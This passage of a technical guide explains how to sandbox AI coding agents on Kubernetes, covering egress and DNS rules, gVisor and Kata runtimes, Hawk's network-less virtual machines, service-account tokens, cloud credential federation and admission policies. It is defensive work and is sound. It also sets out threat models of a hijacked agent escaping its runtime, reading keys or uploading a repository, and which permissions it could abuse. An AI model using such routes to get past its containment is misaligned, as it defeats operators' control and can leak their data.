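The guide claims that the agent therefore can't reach the Kubernetes API, the metadata endpoint or other services in the cluster. But neither rule has a `to` list, so both match every destination. They allow HTTPS connections to any server on the internet and possibly to the Kubernetes API, whose Service also uses port 443. They block the metadata endpoint only because that endpoint normally uses port 80. The agent can also query any DNS server. An operator who copies this example should add destinations to both rules.

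A stronger runtime can come with weaker network defaults. On GKE, pods on gVisor nodes can't reach the node's metadata, but pods in microVMs can. For microVMs, Google tells customers to block 169.254.169.252 on port 988, or 169.254.169.254 on port 80 if the cluster uses Dataplane V2. The coding agent's default-deny policy already blocks both addresses unless another policy allows them.

Services that the pod can reach are also outside the runtime's boundary. An agent might get around gVisor or Kata by exploiting a database or a storage driver that has access to the node. Google advises customers to secure each of these separately, and the egress proxy should be secured separately too.

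### Network plugins and sandboxed pods

NetworkPolicy and FQDN rules still work with gVisor. The network plugin creates the pod's interface as usual, and the Sentry starts with one raw socket connected to it. Programs in the pod use the Sentry's own network stack, which builds the packets and sends them through that socket, as gVisor's *Networking Guide* explains. The plugin can therefore filter them at the interface. gVisor's `--network=host` option uses the host kernel's network stack for speed but reduces isolation, so agent pods shouldn't use it.

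With Kata, the virtual machine sits inside the network namespace that the plugin creates, so its packets also cross an interface on the node. Cilium supports this arrangement but warns that it can disrupt connections.

Socket-level load balancing is one reason DNS lookups can fail in a gVisor or Kata pod. A pod sends its DNS queries to a Service address, which has to be replaced with the address of a CoreDNS pod. When Cilium replaces kube-proxy, the standard Kubernetes component for this job, it can change the address during the program's `connect` system call, before there is a packet. In a gVisor or Kata pod, the Sentry or the guest kernel handles that call, so Cilium's code in the node's kernel doesn't run. The packet may then leave with the Service address still in it, and the agent's first DNS lookup will fail.

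Cilium's *Kubernetes Without kube-proxy* gives the fix, shown here as Helm values:

```yaml
kubeProxyReplacement: true
socketLB:
  hostNamespaceOnly: true
```

With the second setting, Cilium replaces the address when the packet reaches the pod's interface. Clusters that use Cilium's defaults don't need this setting, because they already balance these connections packet by packet. Calico's eBPF mode also changes addresses at connection time, according to Tigera's *about ebpf*, so operators who use that mode should test a DNS lookup from a sandboxed pod.

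Packet size is another problem with Kata. Cilium may wrap packets between nodes in an extra header, which takes 50 bytes with VXLAN, a common method. On a network with a 1,500-byte limit, Cilium therefore limits ordinary pods to 1,450-byte packets. It sets that lower limit on the pod's route, but Kata copies only the interface's limit of 1,500 into the virtual machine. The agent's packets can then be too large, which slows or breaks connections to other pods. A team that runs its egress proxy as a pod in the cluster could have this problem on every download.

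Cilium's developers recommend using an init container, which runs before the main one, to set the route's limit to 1,450 inside the virtual machine. The init container needs the `NET_ADMIN` privilege, but the agent's container doesn't. The Kata guide was tested on Kubernetes 1.18, which is now very old, so operators should transfer a large file through the proxy to check that the fix still works.

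Debugging also changes because `kubectl port-forward` fails with Kata. The kubelet looks for the program on the node's side of the boundary, but the program is listening inside the virtual machine. Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation* reports the same incompatibility for gVisor. Both guides use a small reverse proxy in the cluster to reach the agent.

### A virtual machine without a network card

Hawk can run a Kata virtual machine that has no network card at all. Code inside it can't send a packet to the cluster's network, so the agent's access doesn't depend on a packet filter that catches everything else. This configuration gives the coding agent its three hosts:

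```yaml
isolation:
  runtime_class: kata
  allow_domains: [pypi.org, files.pythonhosted.org, github.com]
```

For a task with a single service, Hawk then chooses a network mode called `lockdown`. When pip looks up pypi.org, the node answers with a placeholder address. Pip connects to the placeholder, and a relay inside the virtual machine forwards the connection to a proxy that the node runs for this pod. The proxy checks that pypi.org is on the list, confirms that its real address is public, and opens the connection without sending that address to the virtual machine.

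The agent could take over the guest kernel and replace the relay, but it would gain little. The proxy is outside the virtual machine and would apply the same list to whatever the new relay sent.

Hawk's runner sends commands and reads files through the Kubernetes API, which reaches the container by a separate route, so Hawk doesn't need a network connection to control the agent.

Hawk has two other modes for Kata. In `peer`, the virtual machine has a card that reaches only the sandbox's other services and the cluster's DNS server, while internet traffic still goes through the relay. In `open`, it has an ordinary pod interface:

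| | `lockdown` | `open` |
|---|---|---|
| Network card | None | Ordinary pod interface |
| What limits internet access | A proxy on the node | Cilium's policy, plus Hawk's separate egress proxy where the operator has enabled it |
| DNS answers | Placeholders | Real addresses |
| UDP to the internet | Impossible | Possible if a rule allows it |
| Other services in the sandbox | None | Reachable |
| Rules on methods and paths | Not available | Available with the egress proxy |

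The main advantage of `lockdown` is that the relay remains the virtual machine's only way out even if a NetworkPolicy is missing or the network plugin doesn't enforce it. In the same situation, a pod with an ordinary interface can connect to anything. Because the virtual machine has no network card, it also can't send data in ICMP packets or reach services on its own node, which a NetworkPolicy can't block. DNS tunnelling should fail too, because the node can answer lookups with a placeholder instead of forwarding them.

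But `lockdown` gives less control over requests to allowed hosts. Hawk rejects `allow_requests` rules in this mode, so the operator can't limit clones to one organisation's repositories or have the proxy add a credential. The proxy blocks pushes to GitHub, but METR acknowledges that it doesn't block uploads to other allowed hosts, such as a package index. An operator mainly worried about leaks through allowed hosts may be better off with `open` and the egress proxy.

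Hawk's Nitro Sandbox, another kind of virtual machine that runs on AWS, can combine the two. If the operator has enabled the option, a relay carries the sandbox's traffic to the egress proxy, which accepts path rules and credentials. With the relay, the machine needs 128 MiB more memory and up to one more virtual CPU than it does with a card, and it can hold only 64 connections to the proxy at once.

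If the operator gives a Nitro Sandbox access to the whole internet in this way, a program that refuses reserved addresses can't connect to any host, because the node's stand-in addresses come from a reserved range. Every port also looks open to a scan, because the relay accepts each connection before the proxy has reached the destination.

*Tracekit Box* follows the same approach outside Kubernetes. Its Firecracker virtual machines communicate with the host only through vsock, a direct channel between the two, and the host controls which services are available over it. The system also keeps credentials outside the virtual machine and signs a record of each decision, so a third party can check what the agent was allowed to do.

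Kubernetes has no field that removes a pod's network interface, so a team without Hawk would have to build the relay and the proxy itself. For most teams, it is more practical to keep the ordinary interface and use a NetworkPolicy that allows outbound traffic only to the egress proxy. They then depend on the network plugin to enforce that policy, and should test it from inside a sandboxed pod after every change to the cluster's network.

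## Service accounts and what an agent's pod may do

Network rules and a container runtime limit what an agent's code can reach. But once a request gets through to the Kubernetes API or a cloud provider, what the code can do there depends on the pod's service account, the identity the pod presents to both.

kenhuangus, in *The Untrusted Tenant*, argues that an agent may not need to exploit a flaw to gain access, because Kubernetes mounts service-account tokens into pods by default and the metadata endpoint is often reachable. The warning is fair, but a token is only as dangerous as the permissions behind it. Under role-based access control (RBAC), the usual Kubernetes permission system, a new account can do little more than ask the API which kinds of object it serves. The trouble starts when somebody adds permissions to an account that the agent shares.

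### The token in the pod

Every namespace has a service account called `default`, which Kubernetes assigns to any pod that doesn't specify another, according to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*. The kubelet then writes the account's token to `/var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount/token`. Any program that can read this file can act as the account.

The token is a signed JSON document. For the coding agent, its main fields might be:

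```json
{
  "iss": "https://kubernetes.default.svc",
  "aud": ["https://kubernetes.default.svc"],
  "sub": "system:serviceaccount:agents:coding-agent",
  "iat": 1790000000,
  "exp": 1821536000,
  "kubernetes.io": {
    "pod": { "name": "coding-agent" },
    "warnafter": 1790003607
  }
}
```

The `iss` field names the cluster that issued the token, and `sub` names the account. The audience, `aud`, lists the services that should accept the token. If a pod requests a token for a password store with the audience `vault`, the Kubernetes API won't accept that token. The `pod` entry binds the token to one pod. The API stops accepting the token 60 seconds after the pod's deletion time. That deletion time normally includes the pod's grace period for shutting down.

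In this example, as in the sample token in the Kubernetes guide, the token expires (`exp`) a year after it is issued (`iat`). The kubelet replaces the file at least daily, but the API server extends the default token's life so that older programs that never reread the file keep working. A script that copies the token can therefore use it for as long as the pod exists, up to a year. An operator who suspects theft should delete the pod.

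Some clusters also have tokens that never expire. Before version 1.22, Kubernetes created long-lived tokens automatically and stored them in Secrets, the objects that hold passwords and keys. Administrators can still create such tokens by hand, and deleting a pod doesn't revoke them.

### One default account, many programs

A Role lists permitted actions in one namespace, and a RoleBinding gives them to an account. If several programs share an account, each program gets every permission that any of them needs.

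Suppose a deployment tool runs in the `agents` namespace and has to read database passwords. Its pod uses the `default` service account, so an administrator lets `default` list Secrets there. Every other pod in the namespace that doesn't specify a service account, including the coding agent's, can now read the same passwords. A review of the agent's manifest wouldn't catch the change, because nobody has edited that file.

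Agent Zone's *Service Account Security* recommends one service account per workload role, not one per namespace or team. Mesh rules can treat two agents differently only if the agents have separate service accounts.

### Give the agent no token, or one narrow Role

The coding agent clones a repository, edits files and runs tests, none of which involves the Kubernetes API. Its pod should have no token:

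```yaml
spec:
  serviceAccountName: coding-agent
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
```

The same field exists on the service account, but the pod's value takes precedence, so a pod's author can turn the token back on. The author can also mount a token through a projected volume, which the automount setting doesn't affect. Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* provides a cluster rule that rejects any Sandbox object that doesn't set the field to `false` or that lists a projected token volume.

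A pod without a Kubernetes token may still hold other secrets. In Agent Sandbox's *Self-Hosted Sandboxes*, Claude runs on Anthropic's servers while its commands run in the customer's cluster. The pods have no Kubernetes token, but each contains a key for the Anthropic environment, and model-written code may be able to read that key. Keeping the key in an egress proxy instead avoids this exposure.

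Some agents do need the API. This configuration lets an agent read one ConfigMap (an object for non-secret settings) called `agent-settings`:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: ServiceAccount
metadata:
  name: settings-agent
  namespace: agents
automountServiceAccountToken: false
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: read-agent-settings
  namespace: agents
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
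  resources: ["configmaps"]
  resourceNames: ["agent-settings"]
  verbs: ["get"]
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: RoleBinding
metadata:
  name: settings-agent-reads-settings
  namespace: agents
subjects:
- kind: ServiceAccount
  name: settings-agent
  namespace: agents
roleRef:
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
  kind: Role
  name: read-agent-settings
```

The empty string under `apiGroups` stands for the core Kubernetes API, which includes ConfigMaps. Without `resourceNames`, the agent could read any ConfigMap in the namespace if it knew that ConfigMap's name. The pod that uses this account sets `automountServiceAccountToken: true`, while other pods that use it get no token unless their specs request one.

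The operator can check the result by acting as the account:

```
kubectl auth can-i --list -n agents \
  --as=system:serviceaccount:agents:settings-agent
```

The agent also needs a network route to the API server, which the default-deny policy blocks. On Cilium, a rule with `toEntities: [kube-apiserver]` allows it. After that, only RBAC limits what the agent can do through the API server.

If the agent only needs the contents of the ConfigMap, mounting it as a volume is simpler and safer. The kubelet fetches the data, so the pod needs neither a token nor a route to the API.

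Several permissions give an agent far more than their names suggest, according to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*:

| Permission | What an agent could do with it |
|---|---|
| `list` on Secrets | Read the contents of every Secret the rule covers |
| `create` on Pods | Start a pod under any account in the namespace and mount its Secrets |
| `create` on `serviceaccounts/token` | Issue itself tokens for other accounts |
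| `get` on `nodes/proxy` | Run commands in any pod on the node, without an audit record |
| `patch` on Namespaces | Change labels that network and pod security policies rely on |

The program that starts sandboxes may need some of this power, so it should run outside the agent pod under its own service account. In Anthropic's setup for hosted agents, for example, a small dispatcher that runs no untrusted code requests a sandbox for each session, and only the sandbox runs the model's commands.

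### Exchanging the token for cloud credentials

A cloud provider can accept a Kubernetes token as proof of identity, so nobody has to store a permanent cloud key in the pod. This is called federation. The provider checks the token's signature using public keys that the cluster publishes. It then checks the token's issuer, audience and account against a rule the operator has written, and returns temporary cloud credentials.

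AWS has two ways to give a pod AWS credentials. The older is IAM Roles for Service Accounts (IRSA). An IAM role is a set of permissions in an AWS account, and the operator writes the role's name in an annotation on the service account. When a pod starts under that account, a webhook adds a token file and two environment variables, `AWS_ROLE_ARN` and `AWS_WEB_IDENTITY_TOKEN_FILE`, as KodeKloud's *Pod Identity* explains. AWS's client library sends the token to the AWS Security Token Service (STS) and gets temporary credentials for the role.

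The role's trust policy determines which accounts may make this exchange. For the coding agent, its condition would be:

```json
"StringEquals": {
  "<issuer>:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
  "<issuer>:sub": "system:serviceaccount:agents:coding-agent"
}
```

Leaving out the `sub` line would let any service account in the cluster use the role. The issuer is specific to the cluster, so the role stops working when someone rebuilds the cluster. AWS Labs' reference deployment has a script for this that refreshes the trust policy. The deployment's sample agent uses an IRSA role for its Bedrock calls.

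EKS Pod Identity, the newer method, moves the exchange out of the pod. The operator records in EKS that an account may use a role. AWS's *Understand how EKS Pod Identity works* describes what follows:

1. When a pod starts under that account, EKS adds a token file to it. The token's audience is `pods.eks.amazonaws.com`, and it lasts 24 hours.
2. EKS also sets a variable that points AWS's client library to `http://169.254.170.23/v1/credentials`. A program called the Pod Identity Agent listens at this address on every node.
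3. The library sends the token to the Pod Identity Agent, which calls an AWS action named `AssumeRoleForPodIdentity` and returns temporary credentials.

Datadog Security Labs reverse-engineered the Pod Identity Agent's binary for its *eks pod identity deep dive* and found a simple interface that accepts the pod's service account token in the `Authorization` header. Any script in the agent pod can therefore request credentials just as the AWS SDK does. The pod's IAM role should permit only what the operator would let the model's code do, such as calling one Bedrock model.

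Switching to Pod Identity doesn't remove older credentials. AWS's library searches several places in order and stops at the first credentials it finds. If someone left a permanent access key in the agent's environment, the library may keep using that key and its broader permissions.

On Google Cloud, the equivalent is Workload Identity Federation for GKE. A program in the pod requests a token from the usual metadata address, as it would on an ordinary Google virtual machine, but a metadata server on the node answers instead. That server identifies the pod's service account, obtains a Kubernetes token for it and exchanges that token with Google for an access token, which it returns to the program. The program does not handle the Kubernetes token.

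Azure's version, Microsoft Entra Workload ID, resembles IRSA. A webhook adds a token file to pods that carry the label `azure.workload.identity/use: "true"`. Microsoft's client library sends the token to Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, at `login.microsoftonline.com`. Entra ID returns an Azure access token if the token's issuer and service account match a rule the operator has registered.

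Setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false` leaves this access in place on all three clouds. It removes only the default Kubernetes token, while AWS and Azure add their own token files and Google needs no file. The Agent Sandbox admission policy probably doesn't block this access either, because it checks the Sandbox object, and EKS adds its volume to the pod later. An agent that shouldn't use the cloud needs a service account with no cloud permissions.

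Deleting the pod also doesn't revoke cloud credentials that a script has already obtained. They work until they expire, possibly from outside the cluster if the script sent them out. Operators should keep the credentials' lifetime short where the provider allows it.

### What to block at the metadata endpoint

On a cloud machine, 169.254.169.254 may return the node's credentials, which can be more powerful than the agent's own. On EKS, for instance, the node's role needs permission for `AssumeRoleForPodIdentity`, and the sample policy in AWS's *Set up the Amazon EKS Pod Identity Agent* grants it for every resource. Someone who stole the node's credentials would still need another pod's token to obtain that pod's role, and AWS lets operators narrow the permission with tags.

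Blocking the whole link-local range, 169.254.0.0/16, is right for an agent with no cloud role. For other agents, it breaks EKS Pod Identity, which uses another address in the range, and Google's method, which uses the metadata endpoint itself.

| Identity method | What the agent pod must reach | What to block |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 169.254.0.0/16 |
| AWS IRSA | The STS hostname, port 443 | 169.254.0.0/16 |
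| EKS Pod Identity | 169.254.170.23, port 80 | 169.254.169.254 |
| GKE Workload Identity Federation | 169.254.169.252, port 988, or on Dataplane V2, 169.254.169.254, port 80 | Other link-local addresses and ports |
| Microsoft Entra Workload ID | `login.microsoftonline.com`, port 443 | 169.254.0.0/16 |

Pod Identity suits a strict list of allowed hostnames because the node contacts AWS for the credentials, so the pod doesn't need access to STS. Each agent still needs access to the cloud service it calls.

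For EKS Pod Identity, this rule opens the one address that the agent needs:

```yaml
  - to:
    - ipBlock:
        cidr: 169.254.170.23/32
    ports:
    - port: 80
```

The rule works alongside the earlier one that allows the open web except for internal ranges. It can't override a Cilium `egressDeny` rule for 169.254.0.0/16, so the operator has to narrow that deny rule to 169.254.169.254/32.

The Pod Identity Agent also listens on an IPv6 address, `fd00:ec2::23`. AWS's metadata service also has an IPv6 address, `fd00:ec2::254`, which an IPv4 rule doesn't block. As a second layer of protection on AWS, the operator can set the node's metadata hop limit to 1, so that replies can't make the extra hop from the node to an ordinary pod.

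Google Cloud tells customers who use Workload Identity Federation with its sandboxes to block 169.254.169.254, so that a malicious program can't read the project ID, node name and zone. Under federation, the node's metadata server gives ordinary pods credentials for their own accounts rather than the node's, so access to the address is less dangerous than on an unprotected machine. But on Dataplane V2, pods get their credentials from that same address and port, so Google's advice suits agents that don't call Google Cloud. If an agent does call it, the operator has to either leave the address open and accept that the agent can read those details about the project and node, or have a program outside the pod make the calls.

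Azure has another internal address, 168.63.129.16, outside the link-local range. A policy that allows traffic to the open web on ports other than 443 should exclude this address as well.

The Agent Sandbox admission policy also forbids `hostNetwork` and describes this as effectively blocking the metadata server. But a pod with its own network interface can often still reach the metadata endpoint through the node, so the operator needs the network rule too.

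### The label and the account are separate identities

The Kubernetes API identifies a pod by its service-account token. A network plugin usually identifies the pod by its labels and namespace, and does not use the token. A pod can therefore have no API access and wide network access, or the reverse.

Agent Sandbox's *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy* demonstrates this with two sandboxes on a GKE cluster that runs its own copy of Cilium:

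| | Sandbox A | Sandbox B |
|---|---|---|
| Label `demo.identity` | `team-a` | `team-b` |
| Service account | `sa-team-a` | `sa-team-b` |
| Kubernetes token | None | None |
| `git clone` under the first policies | Succeeds | Times out |
| `git clone` after a policy for `team-b` | Succeeds | Succeeds |

One policy allows DNS for both sandboxes, which also puts both under default deny. Another selects `demo.identity: team-a` and allows github.com on port 443. Sandbox B can look up github.com, but Cilium drops its connection. After the operator applies the same rule for `team-b`, the clone works without any change to the sandbox.

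The guide calls this a policy bound to a workload identity, which a reader could take to mean the service account. It then explains that deleting both accounts would not change the results. The policies confirm this, since they select pods only by label. The clone test alone can't, because the two sandboxes differ in both label and account. To test it directly, an operator can start a third sandbox with the label `team-a` and the account `sa-team-b`. That sandbox should be able to clone.

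The accounts are still useful because the operator can grant `sa-team-a` access to a Google Cloud storage bucket if sandbox A later needs to read it. The demonstration also exports a count of blocked connections, labeled by sandbox and destination, so an administrator can set an alert for repeated attempts by `team-b` to reach github.com.

### Policies that select a service account

Agent Sandbox says that Cilium never builds a pod's identity from its service account. That describes the demonstration's policies, but it is too broad as a statement about Cilium, which adds the account's name to each pod as a label of its own. A policy can select it:

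```yaml
spec:
  endpointSelector:
    matchLabels:
      io.cilium.k8s.policy.serviceaccount: coding-agent
```

Calico and Istio can use the account too, while the standard NetworkPolicy can't:

| Product | How a policy selects a service account |
|---|---|
| Kubernetes NetworkPolicy | Not possible |
| Cilium | The label `io.cilium.k8s.policy.serviceaccount` |
| Calico | `serviceAccountSelector`, which matches labels on the account |
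| Istio | `principals`, which matches the account in the caller's mesh certificate |

Cilium and Calico rely on Kubernetes' record of which account the pod uses, so these rules work even if the pod has no token.

A policy that selects pods by service account is harder to get around than one that selects them by label. Anyone who can update a running pod can give it access to github.com by adding the label `demo.identity: team-a`. They can't change its service account, because `serviceAccountName` can be set only when the pod is created. But anyone who can create pods can choose both the label and the account, so neither kind of policy restrains them. Kubernetes advises treating boundaries within a namespace as weak and using separate namespaces for different levels of trust.

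If a database accepts connections from every namespace labelled `team: billing`, anyone who can add that label to the `agents` namespace can let the agents connect, provided the agents' egress rules also allow it. Matching on the fixed label `kubernetes.io/metadata.name` avoids this.

Operators can limit the damage from a wrong label by applying the default deny to every pod in the namespace and using labels only to allow additional hosts. A pod that loses its label then loses access to those hosts. If the deny rule depended on a label such as `untrusted: "true"`, removing the label would lift the restriction.

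### Pods that start before their task is known

Platforms often start pods in advance so that users don't have to wait. Agent Sandbox keeps them in a pool and assigns one when a user submits a claim. A pod's service account can't change after the pod is created, so the platform has to set it before the pod has a user or task.

All pods from one template therefore share an account, along with its API permissions and cloud role. The `create_sandbox` function in Agent Sandbox's *Python SDK Reference* has no option to choose another account. If the coding agent needs Bedrock and a research agent needs a storage bucket, the operator should create two accounts and two pools. A single account with both permissions would give each agent access it doesn't need, which is the same problem as with `default`.

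The platform can add labels to a running pod through the function's `pod_labels` option, so a single pool could serve teams with different allowlists. Pods would wait under the default deny. When a user claims a pod, a label such as `demo.identity: team-a` would allow it to reach github.com.

This convenience also lets whoever submits the claim widen the agent's network access. A user from team B could ask for the label `team-a`, or an application might build the label from text a model wrote. Trusted code should set the label from the user's verified login, and an admission rule should reject any value the user isn't entitled to.

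Environment variables are a poor way to give each user a different credential. Agent Sandbox can't add them to a running pod, so setting `env` makes it start a new pod while the user waits. The model's code could also read the credential. In the setup for Anthropic's hosted agents, the dispatcher sends only a session ID and a work ID to the waiting pod over HTTP. An egress proxy could use a similar assignment of sessions to pods to choose which user's credential to add to a request, without passing the credential to the pod.

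Changes to cloud identity also don't reach pods already waiting in the pool. EKS adds the Pod Identity variables and token file when a pod starts, so a pod created before the operator linked its service account to a role has neither. The operator has to replace the waiting pods after adding the link. The same applies after removing a role, because a waiting pod may already hold credentials that haven't expired.

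## Assembling and testing a deployment

The operator should create the coding agent's network rules first, so that the pod doesn't start unfiltered. AWS Labs' instructions for EKS use much the same order. The operator creates the namespace and runtime, then applies the egress policies, and starts the sample agent last.

### The manifests in order

This example assumes a self-managed cluster with Cilium, nodes with gVisor installed, and the `gvisor` RuntimeClass from the earlier section. The first file creates the namespace and its network rules:

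```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Namespace
metadata:
  name: agents
  labels:
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce: baseline
---
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: deny-all
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
---
apiVersion: cilium.io/v2
kind: CiliumNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: coding-agent
  namespace: agents
spec:
  endpointSelector:
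    matchLabels:
      app: agent
  egress:
  - toEndpoints:
    - matchLabels:
        "k8s:k8s-app": kube-dns
        "k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace": kube-system
    toPorts:
    - ports:
      - port: "53"
        protocol: ANY
      rules:
        dns: &hosts
        - matchName: api.anthropic.com
        - matchName: github.com
        - matchName: pypi.org
        - matchName: files.pythonhosted.org
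  - toFQDNs: *hosts
    toPorts:
    - ports:
      - port: "443"
        protocol: TCP
```

The namespace label turns on the Baseline level of Pod Security Admission, a built-in Kubernetes check that rejects pods that run privileged containers, use host namespaces or mount the node's directories. Hawk enforces the same level in nearly all of its sandbox namespaces, according to METR's *Isolation Levels*.

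`deny-all` selects every pod and contains no rules, so it blocks traffic in both directions. The Cilium policy then allows pods labelled `app: agent` to reach the four hosts. `&hosts` names the list and `*hosts` reuses it, so a pod may look up the same names it may connect to.

A team that needs to allow Git clones but block pushes would replace the Cilium policy with one that permits only the egress proxy. If a trusted program outside the pod calls the model, the allowlist can omit api.anthropic.com.

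The second file creates the service account and an admission rule, which Kubernetes checks before it accepts a pod:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: ServiceAccount
metadata:
  name: coding-agent
  namespace: agents
automountServiceAccountToken: false
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-pods
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
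    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE"]
      resources: ["pods"]
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      has(object.spec.runtimeClassName) &&
      object.spec.runtimeClassName == 'gvisor'
    message: Agent pods must use gVisor
  - expression: object.spec.serviceAccountName == 'coding-agent'
    message: Agent pods must use their own service account
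  - expression: >-
      has(object.spec.automountServiceAccountToken) &&
      object.spec.automountServiceAccountToken == false
    message: Agent pods must not have a default token
  - expression: >-
      !has(object.spec.volumes) || object.spec.volumes.all(v,
      !has(v.projected) || !has(v.projected.sources) ||
      v.projected.sources.all(s, !has(s.serviceAccountToken)))
    message: Agent pods must not mount a token
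---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: agent-pods
spec:
  policyName: agent-pods
  validationActions: [Deny]
  matchResources:
    namespaceSelector:
      matchLabels:
        kubernetes.io/metadata.name: agents
```

The policy has no effect until the binding applies it to a namespace. It checks only new pods, because nobody can change these fields on a running pod. Kubernetes runs the check after other components have modified the pod, so the check also catches a token that a cloud provider's webhook adds. An agent that uses EKS Pod Identity would need an exception for that token.

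The pod comes last:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: coding-agent
  namespace: agents
  labels:
    app: agent
spec:
  runtimeClassName: gvisor
  serviceAccountName: coding-agent
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  containers:
  - name: tools
    image: registry.example.com/coding-agent:1
```

An admission rule of this kind can read the pod and its namespace but not the cluster's network policies, so it can't reject a pod for lacking an egress rule. The `deny-all` policy therefore has to cover the whole namespace.

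Some of these layers limit the damage when another fails:

| What goes wrong | What still limits the agent |
|---|---|
| Someone adds a policy that opens port 443 to every address | gVisor protects the node, and the pod has no Kubernetes or cloud token to send out |
| Someone gives the `coding-agent` account broad permissions | The pod has no token, and the network rules block the Kubernetes API |
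| A manifest leaves out gVisor | The admission rule rejects the pod |
| Someone deletes the admission rule | The default deny still covers every pod in the namespace |
| Code escapes gVisor and takes over the node | Only controls outside the node, such as a cloud firewall |
| The agent uploads the repository to another account on github.com | Nothing here, because that takes a proxy that reads requests |

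### Agent Sandbox's admission example

Agent Sandbox publishes a longer admission policy for its own Sandbox objects, for Kubernetes 1.30 or later. Agent Sandbox groups its rules by the kind of isolation they protect:

| Area | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Runtime | gVisor, plus the node selector and toleration that GKE uses for gVisor nodes |
| Access to the node | No host network, process or IPC namespace, no host ports and no mounted node directories |
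| Identity | No automatic token, and no token or certificate in a projected volume |
| Kernel settings | The default view of `/proc` and no changes to kernel parameters |
| Privileges | A non-root user, no privileged containers, all Linux capabilities dropped and none added |
| Resources | CPU and memory limits on every container |

The rules apply to all of a pod's containers, including init containers, which could change the environment in which the agent's own container starts. In one example, a Sandbox has a harmless main container and a privileged init container, and Kubernetes rejects the whole Sandbox.

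The project also has an automated test that submits one compliant Sandbox and 17 that each break a rule. The test runs against a real Kubernetes API server but needs no nodes, so it can show that the server rejects bad manifests, but not that gVisor works on any machine.

The policy checks only Sandbox objects, so anyone allowed to create ordinary pods can bypass it, whereas the `agent-pods` rule above covers every pod in the namespace. It also doesn't check whether any NetworkPolicy applies to the sandbox. On clusters other than GKE, an operator who copies the policy has to change the node selector and toleration, or it will reject every Sandbox that fits the cluster's own nodes.

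GKE enforces its own rules for Agent Sandbox, including rules that require gVisor and a non-root user and forbid an automatic token, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Agent Sandbox on GKE*.

A rejection may be hard to notice. If a user requests a sandbox through a claim, the error goes to the controller's log, so the user may see only that the sandbox never starts.

### What Agent Sandbox sets up, and what it leaves open

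Agent Sandbox's *Overview* describes four objects. A Sandbox is a single pod with a stable name and storage that survives restarts. A SandboxTemplate holds settings that many Sandboxes share, and a SandboxWarmPool keeps some Sandboxes running in advance. A user gets a Sandbox by creating a SandboxClaim. The project manages these objects but relies on gVisor or Kata for isolation, which the template selects through RuntimeClass.

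A Sandbox created directly has fewer protections than one created from a template. Agent Sandbox's *Composing Sandbox with Network Policies* calls the Sandbox object a low-level primitive and leaves it to the operator to add a NetworkPolicy. With a template, the controller creates a policy by default. It also turns off the automatic token unless the template enables it, according to Agent Sandbox's *Runtime API*.

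Version 0.2.1 introduced the default network policy. Before that, sandboxes whose templates had no policy had whatever access the cluster allowed, according to the proposal for the change (vicentefb, 2026, *feat*). The default policy lets only the project's router connect to a sandbox. It allows outbound traffic to every port on every public address and blocks outbound traffic to the three private IPv4 ranges, the link-local range (which includes the metadata endpoint), and private IPv6 addresses.

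The release notes for Agent Sandbox 0.2.1 call this default strict isolation. It protects internal systems, but a hijacked coding agent could still send the repository to any server on the internet. The protection also depends on the cluster's addresses because, as a reviewer pointed out, some clusters give pods or services addresses outside the standard private ranges. The default leaves open CoreWeave's internal services at 100.124.0.0/18, for example, and Azure's internal address 168.63.129.16.

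A sandbox can reach the whole public internet if its template has no `networkPolicy` field, but it can reach nothing if that field contains an empty `egress` list. Agent Sandbox's *Warm Pool Quickstart* includes a template that uses gVisor and allows only DNS.

All sandboxes from one template share a single policy, so a thousand sandboxes need only one policy object, and changing it affects them all at once. One user objected that their team gave each sandbox its own policy to turn its internet access on and off. Setting `networkPolicyManagement: Unmanaged` on the template stops the controller from creating a policy.

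Changes to a template's runtime or token settings don't reach every running sandbox. Depending on its settings, a warm pool either replaces unclaimed sandboxes or leaves the old ones in place, and it never replaces claimed ones. An operator who moves a template from runc to gVisor should therefore delete the sandboxes already in use.

### Public DNS servers and FQDN rules

The default policy blocks CoreDNS, which normally has a private address. So that the pod can still resolve public names, the controller sets its `dnsPolicy` to `None` and has it use 8.8.8.8 and 1.1.1.1, the public resolvers of Google and Cloudflare. vicentefb added this after a reviewer warned that blocking DNS would break most agents and tempt users to paste policies that allow everything.

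The 0.2.1 release notes confirm that the network change shipped but don't mention the resolvers. Running `cat /etc/resolv.conf` in a sandbox shows which DNS servers it uses.

These resolvers conflict with FQDN rules that get addresses from the cluster's DNS. Under the Cilium policy above, a query to 8.8.8.8 matches no rule, so Cilium drops it and the agent can't resolve any name. If the operator opens port 53 to 8.8.8.8 without a `dns` section, the lookup works but Cilium never receives the answer, so the connection to github.com fails. GKE's FQDN rules don't support public resolvers either, only kube-dns or Cloud DNS.

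NVIDIA recommends limiting DNS to designated, trusted resolvers, which Agent Sandbox doesn't do by default. Its pod settings list two public DNS servers, but its network policy lets code in the pod query any public DNS server, including an attacker's.

Leaving the shared default in place beside an FQDN policy is worse, because it makes the allowlist ineffective. Cilium allows a connection if any policy permits it, and the default permits every public address. The coding agent's clone and install would succeed, but so would an upload to any other server, and nothing would indicate that the allowlist wasn't working.

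A template for the coding agent should therefore override both defaults:

```yaml
apiVersion: extensions.agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: SandboxTemplate
metadata:
  name: coding-agent
  namespace: agents
spec:
  networkPolicyManagement: Unmanaged
  podTemplate:
    metadata:
      labels:
        app: agent
    spec:
      dnsPolicy: ClusterFirst
      runtimeClassName: gvisor
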